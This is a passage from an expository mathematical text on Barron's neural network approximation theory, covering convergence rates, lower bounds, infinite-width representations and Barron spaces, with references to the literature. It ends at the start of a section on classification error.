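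Later work has strengthened the greedy theory without removing that obstacle. *Approximation and Learning by Greedy Algorithms* (Barron, Cohen and colleagues, 2008) improved the convergence rates for both the relaxed algorithm above and the orthogonal greedy algorithm, which refits all outer weights after each new unit. It also covered targets outside the convex hull. *Optimal Convergence Rates for the Orthogonal Greedy Algorithm* (2021) proves rates faster than Barron's for sets of units whose convex hull is small in a precise sense, and confirms them numerically for threshold units with two inputs. It also shows that refitting can let the network's total outer weight grow without limit, whereas the relaxed algorithm keeps it below $2rC_f$ by construction. *Randomized Greedy Algorithms for Neural Network Optimization* (2024) identifies the exhaustive scan over candidate units as the main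 computational burden in practice, and instead scans a fresh random selection of candidates at each step.

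## The size of Barron's constant, and limits on any approximation

Barron remarks that $C_f$ is often exponentially large in $d$ because it is an integral over $d$-dimensional frequencies, and his bound then requires exponentially many hidden units. He therefore works through families of functions whose $C_f$ he can compute or bound.

### Functions with moderate and enormous constants

The mildest case is a ridge function $f(x) = g(a \cdot x)$ with $|a| = 1$, which varies only along $a$. All its waves point along $a$ too, so $C_f = C_g$ in every dimension.

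Positive definite functions come next. Their strengths $\hat f(\omega)$ are all real and nonnegative, and the covariance functions of random signals are the standard example. Setting $x = 0$ in the Fourier formula gives $\int \hat f = f(0)$. Differentiating twice gives $\int |\omega|^2 \hat f = -\nabla^2 f(0)$, where $\nabla^2 f$ is the sum of the $d$ second derivatives. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then yields

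$$C_f \le \sqrt{-f(0)\, \nabla^2 f(0)},$$

so the behaviour of $f$ at one point controls the whole constant. If each second derivative at the origin is of moderate size, $C_f$ is of order $\sqrt d$, as it was for the Gaussian.

The derivative of the logistic curve is positive definite with peak value $1/4$, so a logistic unit with inner weights $a$ has Barron constant $|a|/4$. As $|a|$ grows, the unit approaches a threshold unit and its constant tends to infinity, although a network with one unit still computes it exactly. A function with a large $C_f$ can therefore still be easy for a network. Barron gives a discrete example. For inputs made of $d$ bits, $C_f$ is at most $\pi d L$, where $L$ is the sum of the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients of $f$. The function that compares two $d$-bit integers has $L = d + 1$, and a decision tree with $T$ nodes has $L \le T$, so both have manageable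 constants. For the majority vote of $d$ bits, $L$ grows faster than any polynomial in $d$, yet one threshold unit computes it.

Radial functions, which depend only on the length $|x|$, are where the trouble usually starts. Their Fourier transforms are radial too, $\hat f(\omega) = \hat g(|\omega|)$, and integrating over spheres gives

$$C_f = S_d \int_0^\infty t^d\, |\hat g(t)|\, dt,$$

where $S_d$ is the surface area of the unit sphere. The factor $t^d$ typically makes this exponential in $d$. The Gaussian escapes because its strengths are all positive and so must add up to $f(0) = 1$. Multiply it by $\cos(|x|^2/2)$ and the strengths take both signs. Their absolute values then add up to roughly $2^{d/4}$, and in 100 dimensions $C_f$ rises from about 10 to about $3 \times 10^8$.

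That figure is for the function on the whole space. Another extension of the function from a small ball may have a far smaller constant, and Barron left open how to find the extension with the smallest one. He also suggested giving the network the squares $x_i^2$ as well as the inputs $x_i$, because a function of $|x|^2$ is a ridge function of the squares.

Ordinary smoothness gives a weaker guarantee. If all partial derivatives of order $\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 2$ are continuous, $f$ has a finite Barron constant on every bounded set. But the bound on this constant includes a sum over all partial derivatives of that order, and a function of 100 variables has more than $10^{40}$ partial derivatives of order 52.

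### Building functions from simpler ones

Barron's case for his class is that functions in science and engineering are often built up from simple parts, and the constant behaves well under the usual operations. Shifting a function leaves $C_f$ unchanged, and the constant of a weighted sum $\sum \beta_i f_i$ is at most $\sum |\beta_i| C_{f_i}$. Products also need the total strength $A_f = \int |\hat f(\omega)|\, d\omega$:

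$$C_{fg} \le A_f C_g + A_g C_f, \qquad A_{fg} \le A_f A_g.$$

For the product $\cos x_1 \cos x_2 \cdots \cos x_d$, where every factor has $A = C = 1$, the rule gives an upper bound of $d$. The true value is $\sqrt d$, since each frequency in the product has coordinates $\pm 1$. The bound is therefore too large by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is not exponential in $d$.

For compositions, suppose that $F(z) = \sum_k a_k z^k$ converges absolutely at some radius larger than $A_g$. Then $F(g(x))$ has constant at most $C_g \sum_k k |a_k| A_g^{k-1}$. This has a direct use in classification. Let $g$ be the log-odds $\ln(\eta/(1-\eta))$, so that $\eta$ is the logistic function of $g$. The power series of the logistic function has radius $\pi$, and for $A_g < \pi$ the rule gives

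$$C_\eta \le \frac{C_g}{4\cos^2(A_g/2)}.$$

With $A_g = 1$ the right side is about $0.32\, C_g$. With $A_g = 3$, which allows $\eta$ to range from about 0.05 to 0.95, it is about $50\, C_g$. The rule no longer applies once $A_g$ reaches $\pi$, so it doesn't help when the labels are nearly noise-free.

### Why a fixed set of functions does worse

Polynomials, splines and trigonometric sums approximate $f$ by a combination $\sum_k c_k h_k$ in which the functions $h_1, \dots, h_m$ are fixed in advance and only the coefficients depend on $f$. Barron proved that no such choice can compete over his whole class. Take the uniform distribution on the unit cube, and let $C$ bound the version of the constant that suits the cube, with $|\omega|$ replaced by the largest $|\omega \cdot x|$. Then for any $h_1, \dots, h_m$ some function in the class stays at root-mean-square distance at least

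$$\kappa\, \frac{C}{d}\, m^{-1/d}, \qquad \kappa \ge \frac{1}{8\pi e^{\pi - 1}} \approx 0.0047,$$

from every combination of them. The squared error is thus at least of order $m^{-2/d}$, against $1/m$ for networks.

The proof uses the cosines $\cos(2\pi k \cdot x)$, where $k$ has nonnegative integer coordinates. They are mutually orthogonal on the cube. Let $e_1, \dots, e_{2m}$ be $2m$ of them, rescaled to unit length, and let $g_1, \dots, g_m$ be an orthonormal basis of the span of the $h_k$. The squared length of the projection of $e_j$ onto that span is $\sum_i \langle e_j, g_i \rangle^2$. These squared lengths sum over $j$ to at most $m$, so their average is at most $1/2$. Some $e_j$ therefore has squared distance at least $1/2$ from the span. Before rescaling, that cosine has length at least $1/\sqrt{2}$, so its distance from the span is at least $1/2$.

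If $M$ is the largest coordinate sum among the chosen vectors $k$, multiplying that cosine by $C/(2\pi M)$ puts it in the class. The error is then at least $C/(4\pi M)$. There are $\binom{M+d}{d} \ge (1 + M/d)^d$ vectors with coordinate sum at most $M$, so some $M \le d(2m)^{1/d}$ gives the $2m$ vectors needed. The error is therefore at least $C/(4\pi d (2m)^{1/d})$. The constant in this bound is at least 8.5 times as large as the one Barron got from Stirling's formula.

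Even with the better constant, the bound bites only at small errors. To guarantee a root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$, a fixed set needs at least $\frac12 \big(C/(4\pi d\varepsilon)\big)^d$ functions. In ten dimensions:

| Error $\varepsilon$ | Fixed functions needed, at least | Sigmoidal units that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01\,C$ | no information | 10,000 |
| $0.005\,C$ | 52 | 40,000 |
| $0.001\,C$ | 510 million | 1 million |

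The theorem separates the two methods only at errors below about $0.002\,C$, and the gap widens very fast as the error shrinks. For $d = 1$ or $2$, it shows no advantage for networks.

The bound also applies when training adjusts only a network's outer weights and leaves the inner weights at their random starting values, because the units are then fixed functions. *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths* shows that, for the larger class of functions that infinite-width networks of threshold units can represent, the squared error of the best fixed set decreases even more slowly, at order exactly $m^{-1/d}$.

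### The exact rate for networks

For $d > 1$, Barron reported that the worst squared error over his class cannot fall faster than $m^{-(1 + 2/d)}$. This limit is faster than the $1/m$ rate he proved, and he left the exact rate open.

Yuly Makovoz closed half of the gap for threshold units. As stated in *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks* (Liao, Ming and Yu, 2025), his theorem gives a root-mean-square error of order $m^{-1/2 - 1/(2d)}$, hence a squared error of order $m^{-(1+1/d)}$. The improvement comes from stratified sampling. On a bounded domain, $d$ numbers determine a threshold unit, $d - 1$ for its direction and one for its offset. One can sort the units into about $m$ groups, each of diameter about $m^{-1/d}$ in these numbers. Two units from the same group differ only on a thin strip, so their squared distance is also about $m^{-1/d}$.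 If each group supplies its own share of the sample, only the variation within groups contributes to the error, which reduces the usual squared error of order $1/m$ by a further factor of $m^{-1/d}$.

*Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths* proves that this exponent is the best possible for the infinite-width class of threshold units if the outer weights stay bounded. Barron's Fourier class is smaller, and cosine units approximate it at the faster rate $m^{-(1+2/d)}$. Siegel and Xu (2020) proved this in *High-Order Approximation Rates for Shallow Neural Networks*, and also showed that no better exponent is possible with bounded coefficients. The exponents for squared error are as follows.

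| Target functions | Units | Exponent | For $d = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier Barron class | threshold | between $1 + 1/d$ and $1 + 2/d$ | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Fourier Barron class | cosine | $1 + 2/d$ | 1.2 |
| Infinite-width threshold networks | threshold | $1 + 1/d$ | 1.1 |
| Infinite-width ReLU networks | ReLU | $1 + 3/d$ | 1.3 |

Siegel (2023), in *Optimal Approximation of Zonoids and Uniform Approximation by Shallow Neural Networks*, proved that the ReLU rate holds for the maximum error over the ball, and therefore for every input distribution. He also gave a lower bound that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors and needs no limit on the coefficients. He calls removing the logarithmic factors an intriguing open problem.

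In high dimensions the remaining gap hardly matters. With 10,000 units, rates with exponents $1 + 1/d$ and $1 + 2/d$ differ by a factor of 2.5 for $d = 10$ and 1.1 for $d = 100$. The constants matter more, and those in Siegel and Xu's theorems can grow exponentially with $d$.

Later work also weakened the assumption on $f$. Siegel and Xu found that $\int (1 + |\omega|)^{1/2} |\hat f(\omega)|\, d\omega < \infty$, with half a power of $|\omega|$ instead of a whole one, is enough for a squared error of order $1/m$ if the outer weights may be arbitrarily large. Liao and colleagues obtained the same rate with a constant that does not depend on $d$. More smoothness improves the rate only up to a limit. For very smooth targets, the squared error of ReLU networks approaches order $m^{-4}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best rate they can achieve with a single input.

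With the ordinary limit on the sum of the outer weights, the ReLU exponent is the same on every convex body, but it can depend on the body's shape if the limit is relaxed. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Boundary Geometry Determines Optimal Shallow ReLU Approximation under Weighted Coefficient Constraints*, relax it for units that are active only on a small cap near the boundary. Under one such rule in three dimensions, the exponent for the root-mean-square error is 1 on a cube, $4/5$ on a cylinder and $7/10$ on a ball. A ball has small caps in every direction, so there are many more units under the relaxed limit to approximate.

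### How much of the advantage belongs to networks

Cosine units do at least as well as sigmoidal ones in all of this, which suggests that the gain over fixed functions comes from choosing the cosines after seeing $f$. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, extend this argument by counting bits instead of parameters. A parameter count can be very misleading, because the formula $\theta_1 \cos(\theta_2 \cos(\lfloor \theta_3 x \rfloor))$ comes arbitrarily close to any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 with only three parameters, but those parameters must be specified with enormous precision.

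$N$ bits can specify at most $2^N$ different approximations, so the achievable error depends on how well $2^N$ points can cover the class. For Barron's class the best squared error is of order $N^{-(1 + 2/d)}$, up to logarithms, and no architecture can do better. For functions known only to have $r$ square-integrable derivatives, the same argument gives $N^{-2r/d}$, which shrinks far more slowly unless $r$ grows with $d$. By this measure Barron's class is easy to approximate because it is small, and Siegel and Xu say much the same about their own results.

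Depth does not remove the limit either. Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, show that deep ReLU networks with $S$ nonzero parameters reach a squared error of $S^{-(1+2/d)}$ on Barron's class, up to logarithms. This is the same rate as for cosine networks with one hidden layer, and it is optimal for networks of moderate depth with bounded weights.

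### Radial functions and a second hidden layer

Outside Barron's class, a second hidden layer can greatly reduce the width a network needs. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, constructed radial functions that a small network with two hidden layers can approximate, but on which a network with one hidden layer cannot reach even a fixed constant accuracy unless its width is exponential in $d$. They averaged the error over an input distribution that they constructed along with the function.

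With two hidden layers, the first can approximate each $x_i^2$ by a staircase in one variable, and the sum of these staircases approximates $|x|^2$. The second layer then needs only another staircase, for a function of that single number. Barron's trick of supplying the squares as extra inputs replaces the first layer. His theorem also implies that if no network of width $m$ with one hidden layer gets below squared error $\varepsilon$ on a ball of radius $r$, then $C_f \ge \sqrt{\varepsilon m}/(2r)$. So a function on a ball of moderate radius that needs exponential width with one hidden layer must have an exponentially large Barron constant.

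The result depends on functions that oscillate quickly, with slopes that grow polynomially in $d$. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, showed that it does not hold for radial functions whose slope stays bounded as $d$ grows. For these functions, one hidden layer of width polynomial in $d$ is enough for any fixed accuracy $\varepsilon$, and width polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ is enough for any fixed $d$. So for gently varying radial functions, a huge $C_f$ may only mean that Barron's bound is loose.

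### Finding the network

Barron left open whether his accurate networks can be found in polynomial time, and the cosines from his lower bound show why this is hard. In 100 dimensions there are $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$ cosines $\cos(2\pi k \cdot x)$ with every coordinate of $k$ equal to 0 or 1, and on the cube their constants are at most $200\pi \approx 630$. Suppose the target is one of these cosines, and an algorithm tests them one at a time by their correlation with the target. Every wrong candidate has correlation exactly zero, so testing it rules out only that candidate. *From Approximation to Emergence* covers lower bounds for shallow networks that use orthogonal families like this one.

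Hardness results for training support the same conclusion. Van Vu proved in the 1990s that, for several classes of network, it is NP-hard to come within a fixed margin of the smallest possible squared error on an arbitrary data set. This does not settle Barron's question, because his data come from a function with a moderate constant and he asks for an error of order $C_f^2/m$, which may be well above the smallest possible one.

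Barron and Curtis McDonald have since replaced the search for the best unit with random sampling. In a Bayesian treatment, one draws a unit's inner weights $w$ from a posterior distribution, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. The usual method is a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. Such walks are provably fast when the density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave, so it has a single peak and no valleys to cross. But the posterior for a hidden unit generally has many peaks.

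McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors*, get around this with an auxiliary random variable $\xi$. They choose the distribution of $\xi$ given $w$ so that the distribution of $w$ given $\xi$ is log-concave. If the marginal distribution of $\xi$ is also log-concave, drawing $\xi$ and then $w$ given $\xi$ produces an exact draw from the original many-peaked posterior, and each step takes a low-order polynomial number of iterations.

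The method depends on that condition on $\xi$, which has to be proved for each choice of prior and data. A fast sampler resolves Barron's question only if networks made of typical draws are also accurate for every function in his class, which is a separate statistical claim.

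## Writing a function exactly as an infinite-width network

Barron's proof reaches $f$ only as a limit of weighted averages of units. Later authors wrote $f$ as an exact integral over units, which is an infinite-width network. The finite list of outer weights becomes a signed measure, which can put positive or negative weight on each possible unit. Its mass is the total weight, with negative weight counted as positive.

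### One input variable

With one input, the fundamental theorem of calculus already does the work. If $g$ is differentiable and $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then

$$g(x) - g(0) = \int_0^x g'(b)\, db = \int_0^1 \mathbf 1[x \ge b]\, g'(b)\, db.$$

The right side is a network with one threshold unit for every $b$ between 0 and 1, and the unit at $b$ has outer weight $g'(b)\,db$. The mass is $\int_0^1 |g'(b)|\, db$, the total rise and fall of $g$, so stretches where $g$ is flat add nothing to it.

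For $g(x) = x^2$ the weight $2b$ has mass 1, so it is a probability density. If we draw 100 thresholds from this density and give each unit outer weight $1/100$, the sampling lemma bounds the root-mean-square error by $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. This bound is somewhat pessimistic, since the sampled network's output at $x$ is the share of the 100 draws that fall below $x$, and its standard deviation is at most 0.05. A grid of 100 evenly spaced steps keeps the error below 0.02 everywhere, because the slope of $x^2$ is at most 2. Random thresholds leave gaps and clusters that a grid avoids, so with $m$ units the sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ and the grid error like $1/m$.

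The grid loses this advantage as the number of inputs grows. A grid of $m$ cells in $d$ dimensions has an error of order $m^{-1/d}$, which is already no better than sampling when $d = 2$. For a function of mass 1, 100 sampled threshold units still guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in any dimension.

### The formula for many inputs

To get a formula in $d$ dimensions, Telgarsky applies the one-variable identity to each wave in $f$. Let $x$ lie in the ball of radius $r$, and start from the cosine formula in Barron's proof:

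$$f(x) - f(0) = \int \big[\cos(\omega \cdot x + \theta(\omega)) - \cos\theta(\omega)\big]\,|\hat f(\omega)|\, d\omega.$$

The derivative of the cosine is minus the sine, so the bracket equals $-\int_0^{\omega \cdot x} \sin(t + \theta)\, dt$. The upper limit $\omega \cdot x$ lies between $-r|\omega|$ and $r|\omega|$. If it is positive, a threshold unit can switch the integrand off beyond $t = \omega \cdot x$, as in one dimension. If it is negative, the integral runs backwards, and units that face the other way do the same job. Both cases fit into one line:

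$$-\int_0^{r|\omega|} \mathbf 1[\omega \cdot x \ge t]\, \sin(t + \theta)\, dt + \int_{-r|\omega|}^0 \mathbf 1[\omega \cdot x \le t]\, \sin(t + \theta)\, dt.$$

For any given $x$, at most one of the two integrals is nonzero. Putting this back into the cosine formula gives

$$\begin{aligned} f(x) = f(0) &- \int\!\!\int_0^{r|\omega|} \mathbf 1[\omega \cdot x \ge t]\, \sin(t + \theta(\omega))\, |\hat f(\omega)|\, dt\, d\omega \\ &+ \int\!\!\int_{-r|\omega|}^0 \mathbf 1[\omega \cdot x \le t]\, \sin(t + \theta(\omega))\, |\hat f(\omega)|\, dt\, d\omega. \end{aligned}$$

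Every term is a threshold unit with direction $\omega$ and threshold $t$, and its outer weight is $\pm\sin(t + \theta(\omega))\,|\hat f(\omega)|$. The sine is at most 1 in size and the thresholds for each $\omega$ fill an interval of length $2r|\omega|$, so the mass is

$$\int |\hat f(\omega)| \int_{-r|\omega|}^{r|\omega|} |\sin(t + \theta(\omega))|\, dt\, d\omega \;\le\; 2r \int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\, d\omega = 2rC_f.$$

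Barron obtained the same $2rC_f$ by dividing each wave by $|\omega|$ and bounding its slope. Here the factor $|\omega|$ appears because the interval of thresholds is longer for a higher-frequency wave.

The formula holds at every point of the ball and does not involve $\mu$, so the same network works for every $\mu$. Barron, by contrast, had to avoid placing steps at positions where $\mu$ puts positive probability.

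The bound $2rC_f$ is not tight. For $f(x) = \cos(\omega_0 \cdot x)$ with $|\omega_0| = 10$ on the unit ball, the exact mass is $\int_{-10}^{10} |\sin t|\, dt \approx 12.3$, while $2rC_f = 20$. The integral is the total rise and fall of the wave across the ball.

We can choose where to start each wave. Ji, Telgarsky and Xian (2019), in *Neural tangent kernels, transportation mappings, and universal approximation*, start it at the edge of the ball instead of the centre. Then all thresholds for a given $\omega$ face the same way, and the bound on the mass is still $2rC_f$, but the constant term is no longer $f(0)$. They also show that, on the unit ball, dropping all frequencies with $|\omega| > K$ changes the function by at most $2\int_{|\omega| > K} |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\, d\omega$, which tends to zero as $K$ grows if $C_f$ is finite.

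### Sampling a signed measure

The sampling lemma needs a probability distribution, and the measure in the formula takes both signs. The remedy is to sample the size of the weight and carry its sign along. Let $M$ be the mass. Draw a unit with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight, and let $s$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of that weight. After $m$ independent draws, the finite network is

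$$f_m(x) = f(0) + \frac{M}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m s_i\, \varphi_i(x).$$

Its expected value at each $x$ is exactly $f(x)$. Each draw contributes a function $M s_i \varphi_i$ whose norm is at most $M$, because threshold units never exceed 1. The lemma therefore gives some network with

$$\|f - f_m\|^2_{L^2(\mu)} \le \frac{M^2}{m} \le \frac{(2rC_f)^2}{m},$$

which is Barron's first bound. To draw a unit from the Fourier formula, pick $\omega$ with density proportional to $|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|$ and then $t$ uniformly between $-r|\omega|$ and $r|\omega|$. Keep the pair with probability $|\sin(t + \theta(\omega))|$, and otherwise start again.

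A root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the unit ball thus takes at most $4C_f^2/\varepsilon^2$ units. Telgarsky's notes describe the scaling as $C/\varepsilon^2$, which omits the square on $C$. The square is needed because measuring $f$ in centimetres instead of metres multiplies both $C_f$ and $\varepsilon$ by 100, which should not change the number of network units.

Using the exact mass also reduces the number of units needed. For the wave with frequency 10, about 15,200 threshold units are enough for a squared error of 0.01, compared with 40,000 from the bound with $2rC_f$. Shifting the units down by $1/2$, as Barron did in his late improvement, reduces these numbers to 3,800 and 10,000.

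The lemma promises only that one good draw exists, but most draws are good. Ji, Telgarsky and Xian show that with probability at least $1 - \eta$ the error is at most

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt m}\big(1 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\eta)}\big).$$

For $\eta = 0.01$ the bracket is about 4. They also bound the largest error on the unit ball. This bound has an extra factor of order $\sqrt{d \ln m}$ for threshold units, and no extra factor that depends on $d$ for ReLU units with bounded inner weights.

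### ReLU units need a second moment

A threshold unit adds a jump, and a ReLU unit adds a change of slope. The one-variable formula for ReLU units therefore involves the second derivative. Bach (2026), in *Adaptivity in Machine Learning*, gets it from Taylor's formula with integral remainder, for $x$ between $-1$ and 1:

$$g(x) = g(-1) + (x + 1)\,g'(-1) + \int_{-1}^1 \max(0, x - b)\, g''(b)\, db.$$

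The mass of the integral is now $\int |g''|$, the total absolute change in slope. The constant and linear terms need only a few more ReLU units, since $z = \max(0, z) - \max(0, -z)$.

Klusowski and Barron (2016), in *Approximation by Combinations of ReLU and Squared ReLU Ridge Functions*, carry this over to waves. Their identity holds whenever $|z| \le c$:

$$e^{iz} - iz - 1 = -\int_0^c \big[\max(0, z - u)\, e^{iu} + \max(0, -z - u)\, e^{-iu}\big]\, du.$$

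Set $z = \omega \cdot x$ and $c = |\omega|$ on the unit ball, and write $a = \omega/|\omega|$ and $u = |\omega| t$. Multiplying by $\hat f(\omega)$ and integrating over $\omega$ gives

$$f(x) = f(0) + x \cdot \nabla f(0) - \int |\omega|^2\, |\hat f(\omega)| \int_0^1 h_{\omega,t}(x)\, dt\, d\omega,$$

$$h_{\omega,t}(x) = \max(0, a \cdot x - t)\cos(|\omega| t + \theta) + \max(0, -a \cdot x - t)\cos(|\omega| t - \theta).$$

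One factor $|\omega|$ comes from rescaling each unit to an inner weight of length 1, and the other from the length of the interval of thresholds. The mass is at most $2\int |\omega|^2\,|\hat f(\omega)|\, d\omega$, so the formula needs a finite second moment of $\hat f$ where the threshold formula needed only the first. (Klusowski and Barron work on the cube with coordinates between $-1$ and 1, and replace the length $|\omega|$ by the sum of the absolute coordinates.)

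The extra power of $|\omega|$ makes the total change of slope grow faster with frequency than the total rise and fall. In the example with frequency 10, the total rise and fall is 12.3 and the total change of slope is about 131. At frequency 100, they are about 127 and 12,700.

A finite ReLU network can reach Barron's $1/m$ rate when only the first moment is finite, because pairs of ReLU units can form steep ramps. But steeper ramps need larger inner weights, and for some functions the limit is not a ReLU network of finite mass. A finite second moment makes it possible to control the weights. Klusowski and Barron's networks have a maximum error of order $m^{-1/2 - 1/d}$ on the cube, up to a factor of $\sqrt{d + \ln m}$, with the absolute inner weights of every unit summing to 1 and every threshold between 0 and 1. Barron's sigmoidal networks needed increasingly steep units to reach even $m^{-1/2}$.

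### Infinite-width Barron spaces

A function has many representations as an infinite-width network, and the one given by the Fourier formula may have more mass than necessary. Like Barron's constant, that representation also depends on how $f$ extends beyond the ball. A natural measure of complexity is therefore the smallest mass among all representations of $f$.

Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, does this for a general family of units $\varphi_v$ with weights $v$ from a compact set. His space $\mathcal F_1$ contains every function

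$$f(x) = \int \varphi_v(x)\, d\nu(v)$$

with $\nu$ a signed measure of finite mass. The norm of $f$ is the smallest mass of any such $\nu$, known as the variation norm. A finite network $\sum_k c_k \varphi_{v_k}$ has norm at most $\sum_k |c_k|$, however many units it has. A function $g(a \cdot x)$ with $|a| = 1$ has norm at most that of $g$ in one dimension, since a network for $g$ can simply point all its units along $a$.

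Bach contrasts $\mathcal F_1$ with a smaller space, $\mathcal F_2$. Both norms are defined by writing $f(x) = \int p(v)\,\varphi_v(x)\, d\tau(v)$, where $\tau$ is a probability distribution over the weights, fixed in advance. The $\mathcal F_1$ norm is the smallest possible value of $\int |p|\, d\tau$. The $\mathcal F_2$ norm is the smallest possible value of $(\int p^2\, d\tau)^{1/2}$, which is at least as large as the $\mathcal F_1$ norm. $\mathcal F_2$ is a Hilbert space with a kernel, so it suits standard kernel methods, and one can approximate its members by drawing units from $\tau$ without knowing $f$. However, a single unit has norm at most 1 in $\mathcal F_1$ but in general does not belong to $\mathcal F_2$, because no function $p$ can put all the weight on one point. Barron's lower bound exposed the same difficulty for functions fixed in advance.

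Weinan E, Chao Ma and Lei Wu define the space for ReLU units in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models* (2019). They write $f$ as an average over a probability distribution $\rho$ on outer weights $a$, inner weights $w$ and offsets $c$:

$$f(x) = E_{(a,w,c) \sim \rho}\big[a \max(0, w \cdot x + c)\big].$$

The norm is the smallest possible average, over the units, of $|a|$ times the size of $(w, c)$. For ReLU units this product has to include the inner weights, because doubling $w$ and $c$ doubles the unit's output, whereas it leaves a threshold unit's output unchanged. One could also penalise the $p$-th power of the product, but for ReLU units this gives the same space for every $p$. This is because one can draw units with a large product more often and shrink their outer weights in proportion, until the product is the same for every unit.

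E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions*, prove that finite networks approximate every function in this space at the sampling rate, and that any limit of finite networks with bounded norm belongs to the space. Every function in the space is also Lipschitz.

*Solving the Poisson Equation with Dirichlet data by shallow ReLU$^\alpha$-networks* (2024) lists $\mathcal F_1$, "Radon-BV" and "variation space" as names for the same ReLU space. It also lists "representational" Barron space, a name that distinguishes it from the "spectral" Barron space, which is defined by the Fourier transform. The name Radon-BV reflects work by Greg Ongie and co-authors, and by Rahul Parhi and Robert Nowak, who describe the space through the Radon transform, which integrates a function over every hyperplane. This transform suits ReLU networks because each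 unit bends only along one hyperplane.

### How the spaces compare with Barron's Fourier class

For some years the literature treated these spaces as nearly interchangeable. Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, showed that they differ a good deal. On any bounded region they collect three inclusions:

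- The ReLU space lies inside the threshold space, because $\max(0, y) = \int_0^c \mathbf 1[y \ge t]\, dt$ for $|y| \le c$.
- The Fourier Barron class lies inside the threshold space, by Barron's argument or the exact formula above.
- The functions with $\int (1 + |\omega|)^2\,|\hat f(\omega)|\, d\omega < \infty$ lie inside the ReLU space.

An earlier paper credited Barron with proving that his whole class lies inside the ReLU space. He proved this only for the threshold space, and it is false for the ReLU space. Caragea and colleagues prove that, on every region with an interior, the class with weight $(1 + |\omega|)^\alpha$ lies inside the ReLU space only if $\alpha \ge 2$. Along any line parallel to a coordinate axis, the slope of a function in the ReLU space has total variation at most four times the function's norm in that space. A wave of frequency $n$ has slope variation of order $n^2$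 but a Fourier norm of order $n^\alpha$. If the inclusion held, the slope variation would be at most a constant multiple of the Fourier norm for every $n$, which forces $\alpha \ge 2$.

One can also write down a function that is in one space and not the other. Let

$$h(z) = \sum_{k=1}^\infty \frac{\cos(2^k \pi z)}{2^k \pi\, k^2}, \qquad h'(z) = -\sum_{k=1}^\infty \frac{\sin(2^k \pi z)}{k^2}.$$

The Barron constant of $h$ is $\sum 1/k^2 \approx 1.64$, but $h'$ has infinite total variation between $-1$ and 1. If the total variation were a finite number $V$, integration by parts would give $\big|\int_{-1}^1 h'(z) \sin(2^k \pi z)\, dz\big| \le 2V/(2^k \pi)$. The integral equals $-1/k^2$, which shrinks far more slowly than $2^{-k}$, so this bound fails for large $k$. Replacing $2^k$ in the denominator of $h$ by $2^{\alpha k}$ gives a counterexample for every $\alpha < 2$.

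The inclusion fails in the other direction as well. A ReLU unit belongs to the ReLU space but has a kink, and a function with finite Barron constant has a continuous gradient. The table compares four functions of the first coordinate on the unit ball. Since only one coordinate matters, the smallest threshold mass is the total rise and fall along it, and the smallest ReLU mass is the total change of slope. (The masses leave out constant terms and, for ReLU units, linear ones.)

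| Function | Barron constant | Threshold mass | ReLU mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\cos(10 x_1)$ | 10 | 12.3 | 131 |
| Threshold unit $\mathbf 1[x_1 \ge 0]$ | infinite | 1 | infinite |
| ReLU unit $\max(0, x_1)$ | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| $h(x_1)$ | 1.64 | at most 3.3 | infinite |

So the threshold space is the largest of the three, and also the least demanding, since its members may jump.

*Embeddings between Barron spaces with higher order activation functions* (2023) extends the comparison to powers of the ReLU, which are smoother and require one more Fourier moment for each additional power. Klusowski and Barron likewise use the third moment for squared ReLU units. The Fourier class is itself an infinite-width space with cosine units, whose penalty grows with their frequency. *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) studies when one such space contains another if both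 the unit and the penalty differ.

### One infinite network for every width

Barron's theorem gives a separate network $f_m$ for each width, and $f_{100}$ and $f_{101}$ need not be related. With an exact formula, one infinite sequence of draws produces networks of all widths. The network of width $m$ uses the first $m$ units and gives each an outer weight of $\pm M/m$. The absolute outer weights always sum to $M$, and the typical error is at most $M/\sqrt m$. Whether $f$ suits networks then depends on a single number, $M$, and the width only determines how closely a sampled network approximates $f$.

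This separation helps in statistics because the mass also limits overfitting. Bach's 2026 notes consider ReLU networks with bounded inputs, normalised inner weights and outer weights whose absolute values sum to at most $D$. For a loss such as the logistic loss, the gap between average training loss and expected loss is at most of order $D/\sqrt n$, uniformly over all such networks, whatever their width. The same bound therefore applies whether we sample a hundred units or a million from a fixed infinite network.

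The infinite-width form also helps with optimisation, at least in theory. A finite network's output depends nonlinearly on its inner weights, but an infinite-width network's output is linear in the measure $\nu$, so minimising a convex loss over all measures of mass at most $D$ is a convex problem. Bach shows that with $n$ training points some solution uses at most $n$ units. However, these units aren't known in advance, and finding the best unit to add is the same hard search as in Barron's greedy construction. For threshold and ReLU units that step is NP-hard, and Bach left open whether any polynomial-time method could keep the statistical guarantees.

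For trained networks, the main benefit of an infinite-width representation is a target that depends on neither the width nor the sample. Ji, Telgarsky and Xian point out that early analyses of gradient descent required a width polynomial in $n$, whereas the width in their approximation result depends on properties of the target function. They also describe widening a network as resampling the same infinite one. In a wider network, each unit contributes a smaller share of the function, so it has to move less from its starting value. This is why similar formulas work for networks whose weights stay close to a random Gaussian start.

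## From approximating a function to bounding classification error

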